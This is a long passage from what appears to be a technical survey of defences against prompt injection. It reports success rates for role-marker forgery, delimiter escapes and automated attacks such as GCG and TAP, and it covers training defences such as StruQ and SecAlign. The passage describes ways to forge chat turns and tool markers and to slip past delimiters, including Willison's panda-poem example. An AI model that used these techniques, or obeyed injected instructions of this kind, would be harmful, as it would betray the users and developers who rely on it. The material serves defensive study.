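### A test with less encouraging results

Yang and colleagues used different tasks, with 296 items in all: classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether one sentence followed from another, and answering a question about a passage. The injected instruction was to print a certain string instead. The table shows how often, on average, five models printed it. The last row covers only the two models that have a tool role.

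| What came before the instruction | Markers reserved | Markers escaped |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| a forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| a forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Escaping barely weakened the forged user turn, but it strengthened the forged system turn, whose success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues explain that without the reserved tokens, the instruction moves from a separate turn into the user's message, which the model is about to answer.

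Escaping helped Llama-3.1-8B greatly in Zhan and colleagues' paper, but hardly at all against a forged user turn in Yang and colleagues' paper. The position of the untrusted text probably accounts for much of the difference. Zhan and colleagues put it in a tool's response, where instructions are less usual. Yang and colleagues put it in the user's message, where instructions normally belong, so the attack hardly depended on forging a turn.

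A further experiment fits this explanation. Yang and colleagues used the system message to tell the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. With this warning, the instruction without markers succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama, but a forged user turn with reserved markers still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Escaping reduced that to 50.0%. On Ministral, escaping reduced the forged turn's success rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, nearly every attack succeeded with or without the warning, and escaping didn't help.

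Escaping therefore helps most when the developer has already given the model some reason to distrust the text, because it stops an attacker from getting around that distrust by forging a role marker. It helps little if the model would have followed the attacker's instruction even without a forged marker.

### Tool markers that the setting misses

Hugging Face's setting has a serious gap. It splits only the added tokens that a tokenizer's configuration file labels as special, and the markers around tool calls and tool responses are often labeled as not special. One possible reason is that software commonly drops special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text, and an agent needs the markers to find the tool calls in that text.

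Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Many share a tokenizer, so the models had only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the 400 models, the setting left tool markers or reasoning markers intact in places where a stranger could write them. Qwen3 had six such tokens and DeepSeek-V3.1 had thirteen, while Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss had none.

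Yang and colleagues found that 56.6% of 256 tokenizers, counting identical ones separately, remained open to forgery with the setting on. The share varied by maker, from none of the 16 tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI to 84.7% of the 59 from Qwen.

The gap affects the text that agents have most reason to distrust, because web pages and emails usually arrive as tool responses. Zhan and colleagues tested a forgery that used only these unprotected markers to close the tool's response and open a false second one. Encoding the markers as ordinary text would have lowered the forgery's success by 9 to 20 points on the four models tested, but the setting doesn't do that. The unprotected markers are not the most dangerous ones, because this forgery was weaker than a forged system turn on every model, by 18 to 51 points.

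Both groups close the gap in much the same way, by encoding untrusted text with a copy of the tokenizer from which they have removed only the step that recognises markers. Of the 16,415 variations on the markers' text that Yang and colleagues tried, 27.3% produced a reserved token by default, 5.1% did with the setting on, and none did with the altered tokenizer.

Small mistakes can break this repair. Zhan and colleagues warn against the obvious shortcut of calling the tokenizer's inner routine directly. This seems to work on the markers, which are plain ASCII, but it drops leading spaces, loses some accents and deletes emoji. A few tokenizers also need an extra step. In Kimi-K2, five tool markers have token IDs inside the ordinary vocabulary, so the encoder must explicitly exclude those IDs as well as remove the recognition step.

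The program must also track which parts of the prompt are untrusted. An application that pastes a web page into a longer string before calling the tokenizer loses that information.

### HTML escaping in prompt templates

Many developers build prompts with tools made for web pages. One such tool is Handlebars, which Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for AI applications, uses for prompts. A developer writes fixed text with a slot for the user's data. Handlebars escapes the data for HTML if the slot has two braces on each side, and inserts it unchanged if the slot has three.

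*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines whether the escaped slot also protects a prompt. HTML escaping rewrites the characters that have special meaning in HTML, chiefly angle brackets, ampersands and quotation marks. It therefore changes role markers that contain angle brackets, but not those whose only punctuation is square brackets, colons or hash signs.

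Rashidi tested six families of markers and a control without markers in 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting email. The attacker had two goals: to make the model drop its task and print a given word, or to make it reveal a secret from the developer's instructions. Rashidi ran each combination three times on each of four models, with the slot both unescaped and escaped. Including some runs without an attack, there were 5,760 trials. The table shows how many kinds of marker in each family survive escaping and how often two of the models dropped their task, first with the unescaped slot and then with the escaped one.

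| Markers in the untrusted text | Survive escaping | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, just the instruction | – | 88% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% → 88% | 88% → 88% |
| the speaker's name and a colon | 2 of 2 | 100% → 100% | 96% → 98% |
| Llama 2's, in square or angle brackets | 2 of 6 | 33% → 0% | 100% → 94% |
| ChatML's, in angle brackets | 0 of 2 | 15% → 10% | 88% → 90% |
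| Llama 3's, in angle brackets | 0 of 3 | 56% → 12% | 100% → 94% |
| XML-style tags, in angle brackets | 0 of 4 | 94% → 75% | 100% → 94% |
| all seven together | | 68% → 54% | 96% → 94% |

On GPT-4o mini, escaping helped only with the families whose markers it changed, sometimes by a large margin. On GPT-4.1 mini, the overall difference of two points could be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 97% to 91%. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its task in 0% of trials with either slot, so its resistance did not come from the escaping.

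In the first and most important row of the table, a bare instruction with no role markers succeeded almost nine times in ten on GPT-4o mini and every time on GPT-4.1 mini. On GPT-4o mini, the markers that escaping weakened most were less effective than no markers even before escaping. An attacker could leave them out, or use a name and a colon instead, and succeed as often as before. (The comparison between rows is not exact, because the developer's part of the prompt also used the family of markers being tested.) Escaping did bring a 14-point improvement on average over Rashidi's seven kinds of attack, but it offers no protection against an attacker who can choose among them.

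Escaping protected the secret even less. GPT-4o mini revealed it in 13% of trials with either slot. The rate fell from 35% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 33% to 29% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but both drops could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 never revealed it.

These are all older models, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest ones. Rashidi also sent each prompt to the model's provider as a single user message, and the markers arrived as ordinary text, so the test doesn't cover markers that become reserved tokens. Rashidi expects the difference between the slots to be larger on a server that converts typed markers into reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues' results make that plausible, since angle brackets enclose many of the markers they studied, and HTML escaping would prevent the tokenizer from recognising those.

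Rashidi recommends leaving the escaped slot on as a free and harmless measure, but not relying on it. However, escaping can interfere with tasks where the document contains program code, because the model receives altered characters in place of every angle bracket and quotation mark.

### Which conditions for escaping a prompt can meet

HTML escaping doesn't meet the condition that the escaper and the receiver parse text the same way, because it follows the grammar of web pages. It partly works on prompts because some chat formats happen to use angle brackets.

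Escaping at the tokenizer can meet all four conditions for reserved tokens. The tokenizer's files list every marker, ordinary tokens can spell each marker harmlessly, and the program that escapes the text is the same one that would otherwise produce the reserved token. Hugging Face's setting falls short only because its list is incomplete.

The fourth condition is that nothing later undoes the escaping. The protection exists only in the token numbers, so if one program turns the prompt back into a string and another tokenizes that string in the default way, the forged markers become reserved tokens again. A developer checking the defence should inspect the token numbers that reach the model, because a log of the text looks the same whether the defence works or not.

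The first condition still fails for the prompt as a whole, because the model may also act on ordinary words. When Yang and colleagues tested an instruction without role markers, it succeeded 62.5% of the time before escaping and 62.4% afterwards.

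## Delimiting and encoding untrusted text in a prompt

An instruction in plain English contains no special characters, so a program has nothing to escape. The program can still show the model which part of the prompt is untrusted, either by marking the edges of the untrusted text or by changing how all of that text looks. The table applies five methods to a sentence from an email, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

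| Method | What the prompt contains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or tags | `<email>Reply by Friday.</email>` | a few tokens |
| Random enclosure | `K7QX2M9R Reply by Friday. K7QX2M9R` | a new random string for every prompt |
| Length prefix | `《userdata:16:Reply by Friday.》` | a count that the model can't reliably check |
| A mark between all words | `Reply^by^Friday.` | the original spacing |
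| Encoding | `UmVwbHkgYnkgRnJpZGF5Lg==` | a longer text, and mistakes when the model decodes it |

The sender of an email that says "Reply by Friday" is instructing the user, not the assistant that summarises the email. All five methods leave this instruction in the prompt, so the model has to read it and report it without following it.

### Quotation marks and tags

A developer who puts a document between tags usually adds an instruction such as "summarise the text between the tags" to mark where the document starts and stops. This takes almost no effort, but the document may contain its own closing tag, and the model may follow instructions in the document.

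In 2023, a video course by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng, made in partnership with OpenAI, taught enclosing untrusted text in delimiters as a way to avoid prompt injection. In the course's example, the text between triple backticks told the model to forget its instructions and write a poem about panda bears. Willison (2023) ran the example in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, and the model correctly reported that the text contained a change of instructions. He then got the model to write a panda poem in two other ways.

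His first text contained three backticks, so the document seemed to end early. A program can prevent this by deleting the backticks or by using marks that nobody can guess. In his second text, he used no backticks. He praised owls, added a line that looked like a finished summary, and then asked for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote.

The second text, including its request for a poem, stayed inside the delimiters, and a parser would have found the closing backticks in the right place. But the model was producing a likely continuation of everything it had received, and once the summary seemed complete, the likely continuation was to answer the next request. Willison describes his text as one of "an effectively infinite set of possible attacks". His test was informal and used a 2023 model, so it shows that delimiters can fail but not how often.

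### OpenAI's rule for quoted text

A company can try to train its models to treat quoted text as having no authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above the developer's messages, and the developer's above the user's, in its 27 October 2025 version. It gives quoted text, attached files, images and tool outputs no authority by default. Quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, in the data formats YAML, JSON and XML, or in an "untrusted_text" block.

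OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in an untrusted_text block where one is available, and otherwise in JSON, XML or YAML. JSON and XML require the program to escape certain characters, such as the quotation mark in JSON. Escaping prevents text in a document from ending the block early, but makes the document harder to read. YAML can mark text by indenting it, which needs less escaping as long as the program indents every line.

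A JSON parser will correctly find where the escaped text ends. A language model processes the brackets and backslashes as more text, without running a JSON parser on its prompt, and whether it ignores an instruction between them depends on its training.

OpenAI's rule also has exceptions that no parser could apply. Unquoted text can give authority to quoted text, sometimes implicitly. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature normally wants it to follow the project's README file, and OpenAI expects the model to understand this. In unclear cases, the model should use "context, common sense, and careful judgment", whereas a terminal never has to judge whether a colour command is relevant to the user's task.

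The model also has to use judgement about unquoted text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article into a request, and the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for a private number and forward it. Read literally, the rule gives this line the user's authority. OpenAI wants the model to summarise the article and ask whether the user meant to include the instruction.

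OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the order of authority "remains fundamentally unchanged", so quoted text probably still ranks at the bottom. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a main category of risk, whereas the old one treated it as one cause of a model pursuing the wrong goal.

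Developers haven't always known how to apply the advice. In the forum thread *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer asked whether an untrusted_text block should consist of three backticks and the block's name. The developer had tried this format on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which refused to follow instructions inside the block. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is older than the Model Spec, so training on the Spec's rule can't explain the refusal.

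### Random enclosures

A random enclosure ends the untrusted text with a mark that an attacker can't predict. Salesforce's guide *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends random enclosures over fixed symbols. For each prompt, the program generates a new long string from a secure random source, puts it before and after the untrusted text, and adds an explanation of the string to the prompt.

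A random eight-character delimiter drawn from 26 letters and ten digits has 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible values. An attacker who sends a single email gets one guess. The random delimiter stops Willison's first attack as effectively as deleting the backticks would, and it leaves the text unchanged. It does not stop the second attack, in which the text stayed between the delimiters.

Salesforce also suggests repeating the developer's instructions after the untrusted text, a method known as prompt sandwiching. This makes the real task the last thing the model reads before it answers, but adds no information about where the untrusted text ends.

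### A standard format with a length prefix

In 2026 one programmer proposed a standard format for untrusted text in prompts, based on escaping in databases. Each piece of text would appear in brackets after a fixed word such as "userdata", the text's length in bytes and perhaps a hash (a fingerprint computed from the exact bytes). A name typed into a form would then reach the model labeled as data.

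The proposal gives the length of the untrusted text, so a program doesn't have to look for an end mark that the text could forge. With a common format, editors could highlight untrusted text, and companies could train their models on one convention instead of dozens. The proposal is also right that assembling a prompt carelessly and then asking another model whether it looks safe is bad practice, as it would be for a database query.

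For an ordinary program, such a format would work. For a language model, it runs into trouble with each of the four conditions for escaping:

1. *A fixed rule identifies every command.* The format provides a rule, since nothing in a userdata block may count as a command. But a parser can't break its own rule, and a model can.
2. *Every command has a harmless written form.* The format leaves the text as it is. That would be fine for a parser, which would copy the 16 bytes of "Reply by Friday." without interpreting them. To a model, the sentence still reads as an instruction.
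3. *The escaper and the receiver parse the text alike.* A program counts bytes. A model receives tokens of varying length and has no dependable way to find the sixteenth byte or to compute a hash as it reads. It would probably rely on the closing bracket instead, which a stranger can type.
4. *Nothing later interprets the text again.* The model has to interpret the text, because that is what the user asked it to do.

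Software in front of the model could partly solve the third problem by checking the length and turning the brackets into reserved tokens. The other three problems would remain.

### A mark between all words

In a long document, a hidden instruction may come thousands of words after the opening tag. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft presented a way to signal throughout the document that its text is untrusted, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a paper they gave at a security conference in October 2024. "Spotlighting" is their name for three methods: delimiting, datamarking and encoding.

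Datamarking replaces every space in the untrusted text with a mark, such as a caret. In the prompt's instructions, the developer explains that the document has this mark between its words and that the model must not follow any instructions in the document. The marks give the model a way to distinguish almost any phrase in the document from text outside it.

Hines and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the simplest version. Text without spaces receives no marks, so they recommend inserting marks at random places between tokens. An attacker who learns the mark could exploit it, so they recommend using a new one for each prompt. If the program builds a mark of *k* characters from a set of *N*, a single guess has a 1 in *Nᵏ* chance of success. Five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities.

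Datamarking has little effect on how well a model handles ordinary prose. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well on four standard language tests with datamarked text as with plain text. Program code is a harder case because its spaces can carry meaning.

### Encoding the whole text

Encoding makes the untrusted text look nothing like the developer's instructions. For example, the program converts the document to base64 and asks the model to decode and summarise it without following any instructions in it.

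Some codes are safer than others. ROT13, a simple cipher, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. An attacker who knows that the program uses it can send text that the cipher turns into a plain English instruction, which then appears in the prompt. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, whose output an attacker can't easily control in this way.

Encoding is a complete defence when the receiver never decodes the text. A terminal can store hexadecimal digits without executing the commands they represent. A model, however, has to decode the document to do anything useful with it, which recovers any instructions the document contains. The encoding clearly marks where those instructions came from, but it doesn't prevent the model from following them.

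### Microsoft's numbers

To test the three methods, Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole answer, so a summary that mentioned the instruction counted as a failed attack. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

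Without a defence, the attack succeeded roughly 50% to 60% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A warning not to obey the document made almost no difference, while delimiters and the warning together cut the success rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1% for summaries and 8.0% for questions about a document, and encoding reduced it to 0.0% and 1.8%, respectively. On text-davinci-003, datamarking reduced the rate for summaries from 40% to zero.

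The encoding results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did much worse on ordinary tasks when the text was in base64. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model failing to understand the injected instructions. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tasks, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for models at least that capable.

The attack was also simple, and the documents contained no imitations of the marks. Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, since anyone who learns the prompt can forge them. They regard datamarking as the minimum.

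### Later tests of delimiters

Tests of AI agents have still often used delimiting, perhaps because it is the easiest version to add. *RAISED* (2026) describes a common set-up, taken from the AgentDojo benchmark. The system prompt tells the model that tool outputs will appear between the symbols « and », and not to follow any instructions between them. The program then wraps each tool response in those symbols. This requires no training or second model.

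*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) compared this method with repeating the user's request. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | No defence | Delimiters | User's request repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 23.3% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.2% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 25.1% | 16.9% |

Delimiters reduced successful attacks on all three models, but on two of them they prevented only about one in seven. Without an attack, delimiters did not clearly reduce the share of tasks that the agents completed, which rose by 8 points on gpt-oss-120b and 1 point on Llama and fell by 3 points on Qwen. Repeating the request worked better against attacks on all three models, although it makes the prompt longer each time a tool responds.

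How well spotlighting works likely depends on how the attacker words the injection. *PARSE* (2026) describes it as effective against injections that stand out from the surrounding text, but of no help against those that imitate the document's own content. Marking a sentence as web page text doesn't show whether it belongs on that page.

Delimiters did better in a larger test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for command-line agents, with 40 tasks, such as repairing a program or setting up a server, and 56 attacks hidden in files, file names, settings and program output. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models.

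To compare defences, the researchers chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, and ran them on five models. The rates are therefore much higher than on the whole benchmark.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 58.2% |
| a separate model that screens for attacks | 43.8% or 44.0%, depending on the model |
| paraphrasing the untrusted text | 41.9% |
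| delimiters with a reminder | 25.7% |
| marking the user's task, with reminders | 14.3% |

The delimiters identified the source of each text, for example by labeling the start and end of a file's contents. They lowered the attack success rate on all five models, by 32.5 percentage points on average. Paraphrasing, which should have removed the text's commanding tone, made two of the models slightly more vulnerable.

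The result doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. After each closing label, the program added a sentence telling the model not to follow instructions from untrusted data, and this reminder may have produced much of the effect. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers tested the delimiters on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the models, and the runs without a defence didn't always cover the same tasks.

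Delimiters also reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed, by 18.3 percentage points on Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 on GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also judged whether each attack had succeeded. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 attacks that human reviewers considered successful, so the true attack success rates could be higher.

The most effective defence in the table marked the trusted text instead of the untrusted text. It put the user's task in brackets, told the model to follow only what was in them, and repeated this after each new piece of text. Repeating the user's request also helped in the other test. These results suggest that developers gain at least as much from reminding a model of its task as from labelling everything else. The defence lowered task completion on some models, including by 16.9 points on Gemma-3-12B, but raised it by 42.4 points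 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### How a database separates commands from values

Databases had an injection problem too, and programmers have largely solved it. SQL is the language in which most programs give commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and a visitor types O'Brien. A careless program pastes the name between two quotation marks:

`SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'`

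The database parses the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the name as part of the command, which here only causes an error. In an *SQL injection* attack, the visitor makes the rest a valid command, and the database executes it.

Escaping prevents this, since standard SQL reads two apostrophes in a row as one apostrophe inside the text. A *parameterised query* goes further and keeps the name out of the command altogether:

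1. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?`.
2. The database parses it and settles what it will do, which is to compare each customer's name with some value.
3. The program supplies O'Brien as the value. The database compares it with the stored names and never parses it as SQL.

The database finishes parsing the command before it uses the name, so no name can change the command, and the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous characters.

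### The argument that prompts have no equivalent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar remedy for prompts. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training, detection and marking each try to add the distinction between commands and data to a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

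He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but he considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers have to limit the damage it can do, chiefly with safeguards outside the model.

The argument is sound as a claim about guarantees, but too strong if it means that one stream of numbers can never hold both commands and data. A terminal's parser separates the two with a fixed rule. Training can make a model behave as if it had such a rule most of the time, but nobody can check every case the way they can with the parser.

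David C also accepts that marking data can make attacks harder, and mentions Microsoft's results and XML tags. He objects to products that promise to stop prompt injection and to filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A partial defence is worth less against an attacker who can keep trying. INFUSE's delimiters lowered the attack success rate on its hardest cases from 58.2% to 25.7%. Over five independent attempts at those rates, the chance of at least one success would fall only from about 99% to 77%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure would do better.

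Many instructions in documents, however, were not written by attackers. Hines and colleagues call it an "accidental" injection when a model acts on text meant for a human reader, such as "Reply by Friday." The writer of such text isn't rewording it to get past a defense, so halving the rate at which models act on it roughly halves the harm.

Hines and colleagues draw a parallel with early telephone networks, which carried call-routing signals on the same line as the conversation. Engineers moved the signals to frequencies that voices rarely reach, and people stopped triggering them by accident. But callers could still produce the tones on purpose, and some did so to make free long-distance calls. The lasting fix was to send the signals over a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like the same for language models but see no straightforward way to build it into current designs.

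### Recognising the data and obeying it anyway

All five methods show the model where the untrusted text is, which helps only if the model was uncertain about that, and sometimes it isn't. The pnote.eu newsletter article *Prompt injection is not about segmentation* describes a prompt that asked a model to check the grammar of a message in triple quotation marks. The message asked for a joke about pirates, and the model told one. When a model was shown the same prompt and asked which part was the instruction and which was the data, it answered correctly.

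This is a single example, but researchers have found the same gap in more careful tests. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models the role of a customer service agent and sent them 300 messages, some of which tried to make them abandon that role. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could tell from the early layers whether a message contained an attack. That information did not determine whether the model complied, and the researchers changed the outcome most often when they intervened at a later layer, the 24th. The attacks were in the user's own messages, so the result may not apply exactly to attacks in documents.

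*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) warns that a program that searches a model's internal signals for injections may learn to recognise an attack's wording, or the model's awareness of the attack, but not whether the attack controls the answer.

Whether a model understands an injected instruction does not always predict whether it will obey. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) studied another way of encoding a document, showing it to the model as a picture. Models had to copy out the injected instruction, identify what it requested, and separately carry out the user's original task. Gemini could copy and identify more than 90% of the instructions to add something to the answer or change its format, but followed far fewer. GPT-5-nano recognised more than half and followed none.

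A Qwen model showed the opposite failure. When the researchers gave it documents as ordinary text and asked it only to copy out an instruction to replace its answer, it followed the instruction instead in 89 of 90 cases. A test that counted correct copies would have suggested that the model had failed to detect the instruction.

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by ignoring text that the user needs it to process. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three things a model can do with an instruction in a document: execute it, process it as part of the text, or ignore it. Most tests score the last two as equally good. If a user asks for a translation of an email that contains "Reply by Friday", a model that executes the instruction sends a reply, and one that processes it translates the sentence. A model that ignores it leaves the sentence out of the translation, so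 the user never learns about the deadline.

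## Training a model to respect the boundary, and testing it

Marking a document shows a model where the text came from, but no fixed rule makes the model act on that information, so developers try to train it to do so. The usual method is *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. Here the examples contain instructions where there should only be data, and the model learns to answer without following them.

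### StruQ: a filter and poisoned examples

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a counterpart to the parameterised query for language models. The developer supplies the prompt and the data separately, and a program joins them in a special format for a model trained to treat the two parts differently.

1. The program deletes any text in the data that spells one of its markers. It repeats the search until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can push two fragments together into another.
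2. It puts reserved tokens in front of the prompt, the data and the place for the answer. After the deletion, the data can't produce these tokens.
3. For training, the researchers take a base model, which only continues text, and a public collection of instructions with good answers. They leave half of the examples unchanged so that the model stays useful.
4. In a quarter of the examples, they add an instruction from some other example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a false answer to the real task before the stray instruction, with invented markers around it. Willison's panda text worked in much the same way.
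5. The model always learns to give the answer to the developer's prompt, whatever the data contains.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues described the filter as similar to escaping, except that it removes the markers. It therefore loses information that escaping at the tokenizer would keep. It also deletes pairs of hash signs, which had worked fairly well as a substitute marker, so it would damage Markdown subheadings.

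The researchers tested two small models from 2023 on 208 tasks, with an injected order to print a fixed phrase. The table gives the attack success rate without and with StruQ.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| the instruction alone | 6% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| a false answer, with the model's own markers | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| TAP | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| GCG | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

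TAP and GCG are automated searches. In TAP, a second language model rewrites the injection about 100 times in response to the target's answers. GCG tries about 256,000 strings of characters to add to the injection. It uses the target's internal calculations to choose them, so the attacker needs a copy of the model.

StruQ's training didn't include such attacks. The instructions injected into its training examples were unrelated to the developer's task, whereas 68% of the texts that TAP produced against it were closely related to that task. The training still protected against some attacks it didn't include. Attacks using markers that differed slightly from the real ones, for instance by a typing error, succeeded in 61% to 93% of cases on ordinary models and in at most 1% on the trained ones.

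Teaching a model to reject unfamiliar markers raised the success rate of the strongest simple attack from 41% to 70%, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The final version of StruQ had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers.

The method suits programs with a fixed prompt and a separate document. Chen and colleagues did not expect it to work for chatbots, because few users would be willing to mark which parts of their own messages are data.

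### SecAlign: learning from the wrong answer too

StruQ raises the probability of the right answer but doesn't directly lower that of the wrong one. In a program that sorts images into ten classes, doing the first has nearly the same effect as doing the second. But a language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens can give *Vᴸ* different answers of length *L*, so making the right one more likely doesn't ensure that a particular wrong one becomes much less likely.

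Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore gave the model both answers. Each training example consists of a poisoned input *x*, the answer *w* to the developer's instruction, and the answer *l* to the injected one. The injected instruction comes from another example in the same collection, which already contains a good answer to it, so nobody has to write or rate anything by hand. Training then minimises this quantity:

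−log σ( β [ log π(*w*|*x*)/π₀(*w*|*x*) − log π(*l*|*x*)/π₀(*l*|*x*) ] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The quantity shrinks as the model favours *w* over *l* more than it did before this training. On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the wrong answer to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

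Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded in 89% of cases against Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% against Llama3-8B-Instruct. StruQ reduced these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign to 1% and 8%. These were the best results of their time, but the main test always injected the same short instruction and counted an attack as successful only if the answer began with the requested word. A year later, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) confirmed that SecAlign resisted almost all injections found by GCG, but also reported breaking fine-tuned defences with attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

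### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign divide input into only two parts, a prompt and data. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, covers more kinds of message. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposes giving messages different levels of privilege instead. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level. System messages rank highest and tool outputs lowest, as in OpenAI's Model Spec.

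OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, first by having it imitate ideal answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to guide training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the scheme to five levels and penalizes more serious violations more heavily during training. The most serious violations include a tool output overriding the platform's safety rules.

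An operating system enforces its privilege levels every time, whereas a model can only learn to follow them. Chen and colleagues measured a 1% attack success rate on GPT-4o mini, one of the first models OpenAI trained this way. They could access the model only through OpenAI's servers, so they couldn't run GCG or the other attacks that need a copy of it.

### Putting the source into the vectors

A model represents each token by a vector, and software in front of the model can choose that vector. The software can therefore label untrusted text in a way that nobody can imitate by typing.

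In *LTBD* (October 2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues added four tokens to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the untrusted data. They trained only these tokens' vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each example, they recorded the model's answers to a clean input and a poisoned one. They then adjusted the vectors until the model preferred its answer to the clean input, even when the data contained an attack.

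The researchers tried this on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On one standard test, the attack success rate fell from 55–94% to zero on every model. On another, with injections written for each case, it fell from 74–87% to about 2%. On a third test, the remaining rate was higher, at 2–13%.

The position of the tokens mattered. When the researchers placed all four at the start of the prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, 23.1% of attacks succeeded on the first test, compared with 0.5% when the tokens were at the boundaries, with the same basic training. The tokens evidently work as boundaries and not just as a general warning.

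Zhao and colleagues also tested forged versions of the delimiters, which succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases. They call this an adaptive attack, but the training examples included the same five forgeries, and the researchers didn't search for others. The result shows that the model learned to resist those five. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but a developer still has to insert new vectors, which customers of hosted models normally can't do.

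A delimiter marks only the edges of a document, while *ASIDE* (2025) labels each token in it. Every token has two vectors, one for instructions and one for data. The data vector is the instruction vector rotated by 90 degrees, which adds no parameters to train. For example, the word "forward" has a different vector in an email than in the user's request. In tests on several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this method separated instructions from data much better than the usual design and lowered attack success rates, although the training included no examples of attacks. The work covers only single exchanges in which each piece of text is clearly either instruction or data.

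*Role embeddings* serve the same purpose by adding a vector to each token to mark its role, such as "user" or "tool". They resemble the datamarking described earlier, but the mark is numeric and only the software can set it. The model still has to learn what the mark means. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the studies of role embeddings it reviewed report better resistance to injection but did not test forged role markers.

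### Judging the speaker by the style

A chat template labels each message with its author's role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models mostly attribute a text to whoever it sounds like instead, and give it that speaker's authority. This is called *role confusion*.

To measure this, they took passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different role markers in turn. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values, to identify which marker surrounded a token. The words were the same each time, so the probe could learn only what the markers changed inside the model.

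In a short conversation about gardening that included written reasoning by the model gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the markers were correct. The average was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in a single user message. On four models, text written in the style of a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even when it arrived in a tool's output.

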